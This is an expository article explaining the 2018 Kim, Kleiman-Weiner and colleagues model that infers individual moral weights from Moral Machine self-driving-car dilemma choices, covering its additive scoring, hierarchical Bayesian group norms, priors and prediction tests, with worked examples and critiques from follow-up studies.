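# Learning moral weights from Moral Machine choices: the 2018 model of Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues

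## The 2018 paper, its data and the theory behind it

In *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (2018), Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and five colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) presented a statistical model of how people decide moral dilemmas. The dilemmas come from Moral Machine, a website that asks visitors which people or animals a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. The model uses a visitor's answers to estimate that person's moral weights, which are numbers for how much a feature of those spared, such as being young, being human or crossing on a green light, counts for or against an outcome. The researchers asked whether a machine could learn a person's values from a few noisy choices, as children seem to, and describe those values in a form people can read. The choices are noisy because they reflect a person's values imperfectly,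 and the same person might answer the same dilemma differently on another day.

The seven authors are Richard Kim, Max Kleiman-Weiner, Andrés Abeliuk, Edmond Awad, Sohan Dsouza, Josh Tenenbaum and Iyad Rahwan. Their paper combines two earlier projects. Awad and Dsouza had built the Moral Machine website, in work that Rahwan helped plan. The theory came from *Learning a commonsense moral theory* (Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2017), which proposes how people learn to weigh one person's interests against another's. The seven presented their paper at the first conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES), in New Orleans. The programme, AIES's *The First AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society* (2018), lists a ten-minute talk on 3 February and a poster the same morning.

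The paper has two versions with different abstracts. The abstract of the manuscript that the team posted in January 2018 describes a model of moral decision making with parameters that people can interpret. The published abstract instead describes a model "for building moral autonomous vehicles" and refers to young children, who learn moral theories from sparse and noisy data. The equations, sample sizes and results below come from the manuscript.

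### The case against deep learning, as of 2018

Deep learning, the training of large neural networks on examples, was the obvious tool at the time. Kim and colleagues granted that it had done well at vision, translation and even detecting emotion in text, and they expected it to lead to the use of AI in ethical decisions. But training a network often took millions of hand-labelled examples, whereas one visitor to Moral Machine typically answers thirteen dilemmas. Kim (2018) made the same argument in a master's thesis on the model. Kim and colleagues also repeated the common criticism that such networks are black boxes, meaning that nobody can easily tell which considerations led to a network's answer. They mentioned a European law, due to take effect in 2018, which they took to ban automated decisions with an "adverse legal effect" on the people concerned.

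On this view, people do better on both counts, because they learn from few examples and can give reasons for their moral decisions. For the second claim, Kim and colleagues cited a 2001 paper by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt. The citation is odd, because Haidt argued in that paper that people mostly come up with such reasons after they have already decided by intuition. If he is right, a readable list of weights could predict a person's choices well and still describe poorly how the person reached them.

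The complaint about labelled data carries less weight now. For *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers gave up to 10,000 Moral Machine dilemmas to each of a range of language models and measured how far each model's preferences were from the human average. These general-purpose models did not first have to be trained on labelled dilemmas. The complaint about opacity still applies, because the researchers inferred each model's preferences from its answers, as they would for a human respondent. They also used the average human as their point of comparison, whereas the 2018 model was meant to infer the values of one particular person.

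### Moral Machine and what it records

Moral Machine went online on 23 June 2016 as a companion survey to a *Science* paper on self-driving cars, and crashed thirty minutes later. In *Inside the Moral Machine*, Awad and Dsouza recall that they modelled the site on personality quizzes and designed it to encourage sharing. Reddit users and fans of livestreaming celebrities shared it, and within 18 months the site had collected 40 million decisions.

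A visitor judges thirteen dilemmas per session, each with two possible outcomes, and clicks on the outcome they prefer. In one example, the car's brakes fail as it approaches a crossing. If it stays on course, it kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against a red signal. If it swerves, it kills its passengers, a man, a woman and a boy. Each of the two groups in a dilemma contains one to five characters from a cast of twenty, which includes a baby in a stroller, a pregnant woman, doctors, executives, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. The site records the visitor's choice, how many seconds they took and their approximate location.

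Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) explain in *The Moral Machine experiment* that one of the thirteen dilemmas in a session is entirely random and the other twelve consist of two for each of six contrasts: gender, age, fitness, social status, species and the number of characters. For those twelve, the site also randomises which group dies if the car does nothing, whether one of the groups is inside the car, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. This gives about 26 million possible dilemmas, so a visitor is very unlikely to see the same one twice.

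That design suits a study of millions of people, but it makes learning about one person difficult because thirteen choices can fit many explanations. Only two of the dilemmas in a session are built around age, and other factors vary in both. A visitor who spares the elderly pedestrians may favor the old, may care that they had the green light, or may simply dislike making the car swerve.

Kim and colleagues drew their samples from the Moral Machine data, which by their count included over 30 million responses from over 3 million people in more than 180 countries by October 2017. Awad and colleagues analyzed 39.61 million decisions in a study published in *Nature* in autumn 2018. The strongest preferences worldwide were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old; the probability of sparing young characters was 0.49 higher than that of sparing old ones.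 Countries fell into three broad clusters, which they call Western, Eastern and Southern, and the preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster. Because participants were self-selected, Awad and colleagues warn policymakers not to treat the data as the final word on what societies want.

All of these are averages over large populations. Nearly half a million visitors also filled in an optional survey on age, education, gender, income, politics and religion, but Awad and colleagues found that none of these six characteristics had a sizable effect on any of the nine preferences they measured. A model of individuals therefore has to be based mostly on their choices.

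Members of the project have described the purpose of the data differently. Awad and Dsouza report telling the press that they were not prescribing Moral Machine data for training real cars and only wanted to start a conversation. Both also co-wrote the 2018 paper, in which they and their colleagues call their work "an important step towards building an AV [autonomous vehicle] with human moral values".

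### The 2017 theory of moral learning

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues wanted to explain how children grow up able to judge situations that nobody has shown them, involving people they have never met. Adults seldom spell out how much a person owes to a brother, a neighbour or a stranger, and children mostly watch adults act in a small number of ambiguous cases. The proposed explanation, which has three parts, is that children learn weights on a few abstract relationships.

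The first is a way of scoring outcomes that takes in other people's scores. A utility is the score of an outcome for some agent. A purely selfish agent's utility is just its own welfare, $R_i$. A moral agent $i$ adds the utilities of others:

$$U_i = (1-\gamma_i)\,R_i + \gamma_i \sum_{j \neq i} \alpha_{ij}\,R_j$$

Here $\gamma_i$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the agent cares about others in general, and $\alpha_{ij}$ sets how much it cares about person $j$ in particular. The authors call such utilities recursive because one person's utility includes other people's.

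Because an agent could not store a separate $\alpha$ for everyone it might meet, it builds $\alpha_{ij}$ by adding up the weights of the relationships that hold between the two people. The theory has six relationships: self, kin, in-group, all people, direct reciprocity (a particular friend or neighbour who cooperates) and indirect reciprocity (membership of a wider cooperative community). The weight on self determines $\gamma$. Another term, $\varphi$, covers personal feelings that no relationship explains.

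In an invented example, Ana puts a weight of 0.5 on herself, 0.3 on kin and 0.2 on all people, and she can give up 4 units of welfare so that someone else gains 10. Her brother is both kin and a person, so his $\alpha$ is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5, and helping him scores 0.5 × (−4) + 0.5 × 0.5 × 10 = +0.5. Doing nothing scores 0, so she probably helps him. A stranger's $\alpha$ is 0.2, so helping a stranger scores 0.5 × (−4) + 0.5 × 0.2 × 10 = −1, and she probably keeps her 4 units. Her choices are only probable because the theory allows for noisy behaviour by making the higher-scoring option more likely, not certain.

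The second part runs this calculation backwards: an observer sees Ana's choices and infers her weights from them. The method is Bayesian inference. The *prior* is how plausible each explanation is before the new evidence, and the *likelihood* is how probable the evidence would be if that explanation were true. Multiplying the two, and rescaling so that the results add up to one, gives the *posterior*, which is how plausible each explanation is after the evidence.

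Suppose an observer thinks it 80% likely that Ana favours her family and 20% likely that she treats everyone alike. Ana then gives a present to a stranger rather than to her cousin. Someone who favours family would do that, say, one time in ten, and someone who treats everyone alike would do it half the time. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10, so the posterior probability that Ana favours her family is 0.08 / 0.18, or about 44%. A second such present lowers it to about 14%. The prior strongly affects the result after one observation, but less so after two.

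In the 2017 theory, the observer's 80% comes from the other members of Ana's group, whose weights the observer is estimating at the same time. A model that estimates individuals and their group together, so that each estimate informs the other, is called a hierarchical Bayesian model. It lets a learner make a sensible guess about a person after seeing very little of their behavior.

The third part of the theory, called external alignment, explains how learners set their own values after inferring other people's. They move their weights toward those of the people they care about, starting with a caregiver. If the caregiver weights the in-group highly, the child begins to value the in-group too, and so to take on its members' values. This process passes on and averages existing values, but it cannot produce values that nobody in the society holds yet.

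The theory accounts for that through internal alignment, in which learners adjust their weights to fit their own attachments. Say Ana grows fond of one stranger, and her feelings raise the value she puts on that person from 0.2 to 0.6, while her weights still imply 0.2. In the theory, she then chooses new weights that minimize the sum of the squared gaps between the values she feels and the values her weights imply. If the only people to consider were her brother and two strangers, the best fit would shift 0.2 of weight from kin to all people. Her brother would stay at 0.5, and her weights would now put both strangers at 0.4, including the one for whom she feels nothing. The authors' example is Huckleberry Finn, whose friendship with Jim, a runaway slave, does not fit the values Huck grew up with.

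Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues simulated this in a society of twenty agents split into two groups. The agents began with weights that favoured kin and in-group. When a quarter of each generation formed an attachment to someone picked at random, impartial weights predominated after three generations. When agents mostly grew attached to those they already met often, the same shift took around ten. With internal alignment switched off, the weights barely changed. The agents follow the model's equations by design, so the results show what the mechanism would do if people had it. Finding out whether people do have it would take experiments, which the paper does not contain, and the researchers call their implementation "unlikely to be fully correct".

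### What the 2018 paper keeps and what it drops

The 2018 paper applies part of this theory to real people's choices. Kim and colleagues kept the idea that people put weights on abstract concepts, and that these weights make some choices more probable than others. They also kept the hierarchical inference, which treats each visitor as a member of a group and uses the group's average weights as a starting guess for that visitor's own weights. They went further than the 2017 simulations by letting the weights on related concepts, such as infancy and pregnancy, rise and fall together.

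The 2018 model has none of the recursive utilities of the 2017 theory. A visitor to Moral Machine judges from outside and has nothing to gain or lose, and Awad and colleagues did not vary the relationship between visitors and characters. Kinship and reciprocity, which are central to the 2017 theory, therefore do not apply. The utility of an outcome is instead a plain sum of the weights of the characters' features, such as being old, female or non-human. In the 2018 paper, "moral principles" are the weights themselves, whereas in 2017 a "moral principle" was a relationship, such as kinship, on which a person places a weight.

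They also left out both kinds of alignment, so the 2018 model doesn't explain how a learner comes to adopt values. It can estimate that a visitor puts a high weight on youth, but it has no rule for whether the machine that made the estimate should then do the same. The comparison with children is looser for the same reason, because the tests in the 2018 paper measure how well a model estimates values that visitors already have, whereas a child has to acquire values.

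## Moral weights: how the model scores a dilemma

The 2018 model takes a dilemma and a visitor's moral weights and gives the probability that the visitor will make the car swerve. It adds up the weights for everyone each choice would spare and compares the two totals. Kim and colleagues trace the idea to Jeremy Bentham, the founder of modern utilitarianism, who described a moral decision as a search for the option with the greatest total value. The model has to estimate the weights from a visitor's choices, but the scoring is easier to follow if we assume they are already known.

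### From characters to a probability

For each of the two choices, the model starts with a 24-entry list, written Θ (theta), of who would survive. Twenty entries count characters, such as boys, old men or dogs, and the other four describe the situation. Wiedeman, Wang and Kruger rebuilt the model in *Modeling of moral decisions with deep learning* (2020), and their list of features implies that these four record whether the car swerves, how many survivors are passengers, how many are crossing legally and how many are crossing illegally. If the survivors are two old men and an old woman who were crossing on red, the entry for old men is 2, the entry for old women is 1 and the entry for illegal crossing is 3.

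The model then converts the 24 counts into 18 abstract features: male, female, young, old, infancy, pregnancy, large, fit, executive, doctor, homeless, criminal, human, non-human, passenger, crossing legally, crossing illegally, and intervention (making the car swerve). It uses a fixed grid of ones and zeros, the matrix *A*, with a row for each feature and a column for each count. The column for a boy, for example, would have a one for male, young and human, and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying the list of counts by *A* adds up the features of all the survivors. For the three elderly pedestrians, the result is three old, three human, two male, one female and three crossing illegally.

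The score of an outcome, its utility, is each feature's total multiplied by the visitor's weight for that feature, all added together. With the 18 weights written as $w$:

$$u(\Theta) = w^\top A\,\Theta$$

The model subtracts the score for staying on course from the score for swerving, and converts the difference into a probability:

$$U = u(\Theta_{\text{swerve}}) - u(\Theta_{\text{stay}}), \qquad P(\text{swerve}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-U}}$$

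The second formula is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve. When the two outcomes score the same, the probability of swerving is 0.5. A difference of 2 in favour of swerving gives about 0.88, and a difference of 2 against it gives about 0.12. The curve allows for visitors who sometimes pick the outcome that scores lower under their own weights.

Suppose a visitor has the weights below and zero weight on everything else. Swerving would spare one boy, and staying would spare two old men.

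| Feature | Weight | Swerve: one boy | Stay: two old men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.8 | 1 | 2 |
| Young | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| Old | −0.3 | 0 | 2 |
| Crossing on red | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| **Score** | | **1.4** | **1.0** |

The difference is 0.4, so the probability of swerving is about 0.60. If the boy is crossing on red, his score falls to 0.9 and the difference becomes −0.1. The probability of swerving then drops to about 0.475, so the visitor is slightly more likely than not to let the boy die.

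Each old man still adds 0.5 to an outcome's score, so the negative weight on age doesn't mean that this visitor wants old men to die. Three old men would outscore a boy who was crossing legally. Every set of weights implies exchange rates like this, whether or not the visitor would accept them if asked.

If all four weights were twice as large, the visitor would rank the outcomes in the same order, but the first probability would rise from 0.60 to 0.69. Large weights can therefore mean that someone cares a great deal about these features, or only that they choose very consistently, and the choices alone do not show which.

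### Who chooses the features

The matrix reduces the number of weights only from 24 to 18. It helps more by letting the model apply what it learns about one character to others. When a visitor spares a girl, the choice is evidence about the weight on youth, which also counts for boys. With a separate weight for each character, the model would learn nothing about boys from that choice, and thirteen dilemmas are too few to learn about twenty characters one by one. Kim's *A computational model of moral learning for autonomous vehicles* names abstraction as one of three mechanisms that allow a learner to infer values from few observations. To check this, Kim and colleagues compared a simple model with one weight per character to another with one weight per abstract feature. The second made better predictions, which they credit to abstraction.

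The model can only represent preferences that fit the matrix. A girl and a boy differ only in sex, and so do an old woman and an old man. The model therefore has to give both pairs the same gap in score, even for a visitor who would save the girl before the boy but has no preference between the old woman and the old man.

Kim and colleagues chose the matrix by hand. They suggest that a later model could learn the features from data, much as children seem to acquire abstract concepts. They mention the Indian buffet process, a statistical method that doesn't require researchers to fix the number of features in advance.

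Choosing features by hand works well enough for Moral Machine, whose designers built the characters around contrasts such as age and fitness. It is harder for other dilemmas. Sivill (2019), in *Ethical and Statistical Considerations in Models of Moral Judgments*, tried the method on twenty very different dilemmas, from coma patients to bear attacks, and had to invent a new list of features for them. Predictions improved as the list grew to seven features and got worse beyond that. With eleven, the estimation procedure did not converge. Someone who applies the model to a new kind of dilemma therefore has to decide beforehand which features could matter morally, and the model's accuracy depends on that decision.

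### What a weight is not

The paper calls the weights "moral principles", but they work differently from rules. Someone who follows the rule "people before pets" saves the person no matter how many pets are on the other side. In the model, being human is one feature among 18, and enough points from other features can outweigh it. A weight also cannot express a threshold, such as ignoring age unless a person is over seventy. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed twenty members of the American public about which of two patients should receive a kidney. Half of them used thresholds or otherwise treated a feature in a way that one fixed weight cannot reproduce. Others assigned points to patients, much as the model does, or discarded most of the features to simplify the decision.

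A weight also doesn't show why someone has a preference. Kim and colleagues explain a preference for saving a doctor by the value people place on a rare and useful member of society. They may be right, but a visitor who likes doctors, or who sees the white coat as a sign of status, would have the same positive weight. The formula doesn't describe how people deliberate, either. In *Hierarchical Drift-Diffusion Model for Moral Dilemma*, Kim, Pescetelli and colleagues point out that models of this type leave out reaction times and changes of mind. Their alternative keeps the weights on abstract features but treats a decision as the result of evidence building up over time. They fitted it to 6,500 decisions by 500 Moral Machine visitors.

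Finally, a weight may differ from what a person believes after some thought. Of the twenty people Keswani and colleagues interviewed, four changed their opinions during the interview and six lacked confidence in their judgments. Sivill made a more direct comparison, fitting the 2018 model to choices from a German driving simulator whose users had also rated general statements such as "Protecting oneself should have priority over protecting others". In one version, Sivill moved the model's starting guess for each person halfway from the group average toward that person's own ratings. This version predicted 85.5% of choices, the best result in the paper, although its accuracy varied a lot between subsets of the data. The ratings evidently contained information that the model had not extracted from the choices.

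### Do the features simply add up?

Kim and colleagues write that they made the score a plain sum "for simplicity". In a sum, a feature counts for the same amount whatever else is in the dilemma. For example, crossing on red counts against a pedestrian just as much whether the alternative is to kill a cat or a child.

Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling*, tested this on 12,478,340 Moral Machine decisions in which an empty car had to hit one of two groups of pedestrians. They fitted several models to 80% of the decisions and tried to predict the rest. A model with one weight for each character was right 73.2% of the time. Adding a penalty for groups that the car could spare only by swerving, and another for groups crossing illegally, raised this to 76.3%. A neural network, which could combine the same information in any way, reached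 77.4%.

That gap is small overall, but some dilemmas account for far more of it than others. In one, a car is heading for a pregnant woman crossing illegally, while a cat crosses legally on the other side. The woman incurs both penalties, and the additive model predicted that only 41.1% of visitors would save her. The actual figure was 77.9%, and the network predicted 79.7%. The additive model made a similar mistake about age. When a car was heading for a man and could swerve into a boy instead, it predicted that 41.7% would save the man, but only 11.3% did.

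People seem to notice what kind of dilemma they are facing and give less weight to traffic lights and swerving when the choice is between a human and an animal. An additive model cannot adjust its weights to the kind of dilemma. It could put a very high weight on all human characters, but it would then overstate how strongly people prefer larger groups of humans to smaller ones.

Agrawal and colleagues improved the model by adding six yes-or-no variables, one for each contrast that the Moral Machine team had built into the website, such as humans against animals or old against young. Accuracy rose to 77.1%, close to the network's. The revised model still adds up weights, but the new variables describe both groups at once. The matrix *A* could not produce them because it is applied to the survivors of one outcome at a time.

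Whether moral judgments are additive therefore depends partly on which features the model includes. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) point out more generally, in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, that a linear model can represent non-linear preferences if it includes the right features. But each added feature needs its own weight, and a single visitor makes only thirteen choices from which to estimate all the weights.

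### The follow-up and its three experiments

Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, extended the work to 15,226,477 decisions and tested the models on dilemmas left out of the training data. Because the raw data could be misleading, they looked for errors in the additive model by focusing on cases where it disagreed with the neural network. In one dilemma, for example, 99.4% of 649 participants chose to kill four humans to save a dog and three cats, but no more than 25.5% chose to kill the humans in any of 44 similar dilemmas. Agrawal and colleagues treated the outlier as noise.

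| Model | 12,478,340 decisions | 15,226,477 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Character weights only | 73.2% | 71.9% |
| With penalties for swerving and illegal crossing | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| With six problem types | 77.1% | 76.0% |
| With further contrasts and combinations | – | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 77.4% | 76.8% |

After four rounds of additions, the interpretable model matched the network. The process also suggested three effects, which Agrawal and colleagues then tested in experiments with 2,086 people recruited online. They preregistered the experiments, meaning that they published their predictions before collecting the data.

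In the first experiment, participants chose between a dog and a human. They spared criminals less often than other humans in all 18 comparisons. For instance, when the car was heading for someone crossing legally, 65% spared the criminal and 88% spared the homeless man. An additive model with a low weight for criminals would also predict this. The evidence that criminals are a special case comes from the Moral Machine data. The model already had such a weight there, but it still made errors until Agrawal and colleagues stopped counting criminals as humans in dilemmas that pitted them against animals.

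The second experiment is the most direct test of additivity. Participants chose between a child and an old person, or between the same two with an adult added to each side. In the models that Agrawal and colleagues used, the two adults cancel out. On Moral Machine, however, 64% of visitors saved a boy who was crossing illegally in the car's path, and only 52% did so when an adult was crossing with him. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that people excuse children for breaking traffic rules but not the adults beside them. Their predictions held in three of the four comparisons where they expected a difference and in seven of the eight where they expected none.

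It is less clear whether the experiment reproduced the effect. In the supplementary results, 71% saved the boy when an adult accompanied him and 64% saved him when he was alone, the opposite of the pattern on the website. Either the column headings are swapped or the effect reversed. Either way, the 2018 model would predict some drop like the one on the website, because it counts illegal crossing once per person rather than once per group.

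The third experiment concerned crossings without a signal. When the car was heading for a woman or an athlete, people treated the pedestrian as halfway between one crossing legally and one crossing illegally, as one would expect. They were harsher on men and large people. When the car was heading for a man, with a woman on the other side, 14% spared the man, compared with a midpoint of 25% between the legal and illegal cases. Agrawal and colleagues found all eight results they had predicted, and propose that people assume the less valued person was probably breaking the law.

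The sigmoid could produce similar numbers without that assumption. Suppose the man's side scores 1.8 lower when there is no signal, and a signal moves the difference by 1.7 in either direction. The probability of sparing him is 0.14 without a signal, 0.475 if he is crossing legally and 0.03 if he is not. The midpoint of the last two is 0.25, higher than the 0.14 without a signal, even though the score is a plain sum.

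### What this means for the 2018 model

Additive models predicted well even from samples the size of a large laboratory experiment, and in the first of the two studies the neural network overtook them only with more than about 100,000 decisions. This favours the 2018 model, which is meant for sparse data, where a simple sum predicts almost as well and has fewer ways to go wrong.

But Agrawal and colleagues fitted pooled models, which give everyone the same weights. Such models can't predict every choice, because people who see the same dilemma disagree. Even if they always predicted the majority's choice, they would have been right only 80.4% of the time. The 2018 model, which gives each person their own weights, is meant to explain some of the remaining fifth, so the studies don't test it directly. The comparison by Wiedeman and colleagues doesn't test additivity either, because all their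 simulated participants followed the additive rule.

Researchers still use additive models. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) scores policies for 137 countries with a linear utility over 24 Moral Machine features, and Wojtowicz and colleagues describe linear utility as a standard assumption in theoretical work on training AI models from human feedback. This popularity is not evidence that people add features up. Researchers would have to test that by comparing additive and non-additive models of the same individuals, and with thirteen choices per person, the more complicated model could perform worse simply because it had too little data.

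More choices per person would help to settle that. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (2025) describes models built from the shortcuts that people report using. The researchers fitted a separate model to each participant in two kidney-allocation studies, one with 15 people and the other with 40. They report that these models were highly accurate and explained how each person decided better than the alternatives did.

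## Group norms: how other people's choices help predict one person's

A visitor's 13 choices are too few to determine 18 weights, so Kim and colleagues start from the average weights of the visitor's group, which they call the group norm.

Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues had two reasons to expect that other people's choices would help predict one person's. Anthropologists have found that societies disagree about ethics, with some stressing respect for the elderly and others the protection of the young. People within a single, culturally uniform society also disagree. A model of moral weights has to account for both kinds of difference. In the paper, a group can be a country, a culture or a region whose members share customs.

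### Partial pooling, with one weight

Suppose a group's average weight on youth is 1.0, and its members' weights vary around that average with a variance of 0.25. One visitor's choices, taken alone, suggest a weight of 2.0. They are few and noisy, so this figure has an error variance of 1.0. If both kinds of variation follow a normal distribution, the best estimate is an average of the two figures in which each counts in proportion to one divided by its variance:

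$$\hat{w} = \frac{1.0/0.25 + 2.0/1.0}{1/0.25 + 1/1.0} = \frac{4 + 2}{4 + 1} = 1.2$$

The group average counts four times as much as the visitor's own choices. If the visitor answered enough additional dilemmas to reduce the error variance to 0.1, the estimate would rise to 24/14, or about 1.71. The model draws a person's estimate toward the group average, more strongly when it has less information about that person. Statisticians call this partial pooling.

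The result also depends on how much the group's members differ. If their weights had a variance of 1.0 instead of 0.25, the first estimate would be 1.5, because a group's average predicts its members less accurately when they differ more. The 2018 model has no formula this simple because it learns from yes-or-no choices that pass through a sigmoid, but its estimates change in the same way.

The documentation for Stan, a program for fitting Bayesian models, demonstrates partial pooling on 18 baseball players from the 1970 season. The task was to use each player's first 45 times at bat to predict how often he would get a hit in the rest of the season. Complete pooling assumes that all players are equally good and gives everyone 0.265. No pooling treats the players as unrelated and gives Roberto Clemente, who had 18 hits, 0.386. Partial pooling gives him 0.283.

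Over the rest of the season, the separate estimates were off by 0.054 on average, the single shared estimate by 0.031 and the partially pooled ones by 0.030. Partial pooling improved on the separate estimates almost entirely by relying less on small samples, and very little by distinguishing between players. Clemente went on to hit 0.346, the best rate of the 18, so partial pooling badly underrated the most unusual player. It can misjudge moral weights in the same way, because after a few choices a visitor with rare values looks much like one with common values who chose oddly.

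### The full hierarchy

The model does this for all 18 weights at once. It treats the weights of person $i$ in group $g$ as a draw from a multivariate normal distribution:

$$w_i \sim \text{Normal}_{18}(w^g, \Sigma^g)$$

$w^g$ is the group norm, a list of 18 average weights. The covariance matrix $\Sigma^g$ describes how members differ from that norm. Its diagonal holds the variance of each weight, which is large when members disagree about that weight. The other entries show which weights tend to vary together.

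Those other entries let the model use choices about one feature to estimate the weight on another. Suppose the weights on infancy and pregnancy have equal variances and a correlation of 0.8. If a visitor's weight on infancy is 0.5 above the norm, the expected weight on pregnancy is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 above the norm, even if that visitor never saw a dilemma with a pregnant woman.

The model has to estimate everyone's weights, the norm and the covariance matrix together, because each depends on the others. Bayes' rule gives the plausibility of any combination of them after the choices $Y$ in the dilemmas $\Theta$:

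$$P(\mathbf{w}, w^g, \Sigma^g \mid \Theta, Y) \propto P(\Theta, Y \mid \mathbf{w})\; P(\mathbf{w} \mid w^g, \Sigma^g)\; P(w^g)\; P(\Sigma^g)$$

The first factor on the right is the likelihood, the product of the probabilities that the proposed weights give to each of the person's choices. Suppose one set of weights gives swerving a probability of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 in three dilemmas, and the person swerves in the first two but not the third. Not swerving in the third had a probability of 0.7, so the likelihood is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.378. A set of weights that gave every choice a probability of 0.5 would have a likelihood of 0.125, so the three choices are about three times as probable under the first set.

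The next factor is the hierarchy itself. It makes weights far from the group norm less plausible, which keeps the model from explaining every strange choice by strange values. The last two factors are the priors on the norm and on the covariance matrix. Kim and colleagues specify them as follows:

$$w^g \sim \text{Normal}_{18}(0, \Sigma^g), \qquad \Sigma^g \sim \text{LKJ}(2)$$

The prior on the norm is centred on zero, so the model initially treats each feature as equally likely to count for or against an outcome.

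### A gap in the printed priors

The LKJ distribution, named after the statisticians Lewandowski, Kurowicka and Joe, applies to correlation matrices. A correlation matrix has ones along its diagonal and describes how closely the weights go together. A covariance matrix also describes how widely people differ on each weight.

Stan's *Multivariate priors for hierarchical models* builds the covariance matrix from a correlation matrix with an LKJ prior and a list of standard deviations with a separate prior. PyMC, another program for Bayesian models, requires users to supply a distribution for the standard deviations when they create this kind of covariance matrix. The equations in the 2018 paper include no such distribution, so taken literally, they fix every variance at 1. This contradicts the paper's explanation that a higher variance means more diverse opinions on a feature.

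The researchers' code probably had a prior for the standard deviations that they left out of the paper. The omission matters to anyone who wants to rebuild the model, because the size of individual differences controls how strongly the model pools information across people. In the example above, changing that size accounted for the difference between 1.2 and 1.5.

The prior LKJ(2) also favours weak correlations, as any LKJ prior with a value above 1 does. With only two weights, a correlation of 0.8 would be about a third as plausible as a correlation of zero. With 18 weights, whose 153 correlations all have to be compatible with one another, the ratio drops to about one in ten thousand. It therefore takes a lot of evidence for the model to infer a correlation between infancy and pregnancy as strong as the one in the example.

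The equations also use $\Sigma^g$ twice, once for the differences between members and once for the prior on the norm. This may be a slip in the notation, or it may be deliberate, since Kim and colleagues write that a *culture* that values infancy highly should value pregnancy highly too, which is a claim about norms. Either way, it causes a problem for features that almost everyone agrees about. Suppose the members' weights on being human average 2.0, with a standard deviation of only 0.2. A norm that far from zero is implausible under so small a spread, so the model overestimates the spread. Even if the members' weights were known exactly and the variance could take any value, the best-fitting standard deviation would be about 0.28 for a group of 99 and about 0.82 for a group of four. The model would then pool too little in small groups, where pooling is most useful.

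### Ninety-nine people from Denmark

Kim and colleagues illustrated the method with a random sample of 99 Moral Machine visitors from Denmark, who had made 1,287 choices. From these choices they estimated a Danish group norm, a covariance matrix and each visitor's weights, and plotted the results for three visitors to show how individuals differed.

The 99 visitors have 1,782 weights in total, more than the number of choices in the data. Without the group norm, most of these weights would be close to guesswork. But using the norm means that an individual's profile consists partly of other people's values. For example, a chart of one Danish visitor's weights combines what that person chose with what Danish visitors usually choose, and a reader cannot separate the two by looking at the chart.

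Kim and colleagues did not check the estimates in the Danish example against further choices, but they did check the model's estimates this way in a separate test with visitors from the whole site.

### The prediction test

For the test, Kim and colleagues randomly selected 10,000 people who had completed at least one session, and kept only the first thirteen choices of each. From this group they drew samples of 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 people. The model learned from the first eight choices of each person in the sample and then predicted that person's remaining five.

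If the dilemmas come in random order, there is about a 13% chance that the first eight, which the model learns from, include neither of a visitor's two dilemmas about age. The model then has hardly any direct evidence of how that visitor weighs young against old, so it has to rely on the group norm and on correlations with other weights.

Kim and colleagues compared their model with three simpler ones:

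| Model | What the weights apply to | Whose weights | Pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark 1 | Characters and circumstances | One set for everyone | Complete |
| Benchmark 2 | Abstract features | One set for everyone | Complete |
| Benchmark 3 | Abstract features | A separate set for each person | None |
| Hierarchical model | Abstract features | A set for each person, tied to a group norm | Partial |

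The hierarchical model's accuracy rose steadily as the sample included more people. Benchmarks 1 and 2 also improved, but benchmark 3 did not, because it doesn't use one person's choices to predict another's. Kim and colleagues say the hierarchical model outperformed benchmark 2 because of its individual weights, and benchmark 3 because of the group hierarchy.

The paper shows the accuracies only as curves on a graph, so it is hard to judge how much these gains matter. Comparisons using the smallest samples are also weak, because four people provide only 20 choices to predict, compared with 640 from 128 people. With 20 choices, each one changes the accuracy by five percentage points. Averaging over many random samples would reduce the noise, but the researchers do not mention in the text whether they did this.

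The hierarchical model learns a group norm and also learns which weights go together. Benchmark 3 does neither, so any lead over it could come from either difference. The comparison with benchmark 2 has a similar problem, because the hierarchical model adds both individual weights and correlations between them. A version with individual weights and a group norm but no correlations would have separated these effects, but none of the three benchmarks has that combination.

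Benchmark 3 may also be too easy to beat. If it starts from weights of zero, as the Danish example does for the group norm, it has to estimate people's general tendency to save humans before cats from each person's eight choices. A model that started everyone at the worldwide average and then adjusted each person separately would include that tendency from the start. Comparing that model with the hierarchical one would show whether learning the norm afresh from each small sample helps.

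### Which group?

In the prediction test, Kim and colleagues treated each random sample of visitors to the Moral Machine website as one group, although its members could come from anywhere in the world. The results therefore support the idea that strangers' choices help predict a person's choices, but they provide no evidence that countries or cultures are the right groups to use. One could test this by predicting Danish visitors' choices first from other Danes' choices and then from those of an equally large random sample.

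The choice of group could change the estimate considerably. Suppose a sample mixes equal numbers from two cultures, with average weights on youth of 1.0 and 0.2 and a variance of 0.09 within each. The mixed group has an average of 0.6 and a variance of 0.25. If a typical member of the second culture has a weight of 0.2 based on their own choices alone, with an error variance of 1.0, combining it with the mixed group's average gives an estimate of 0.52, well above the true weight. Using the correct group would give 0.2. Awad and colleagues found that the preference for sparing the young was much weaker in their Eastern cluster of countries, so this error could occur for the weight on youth.

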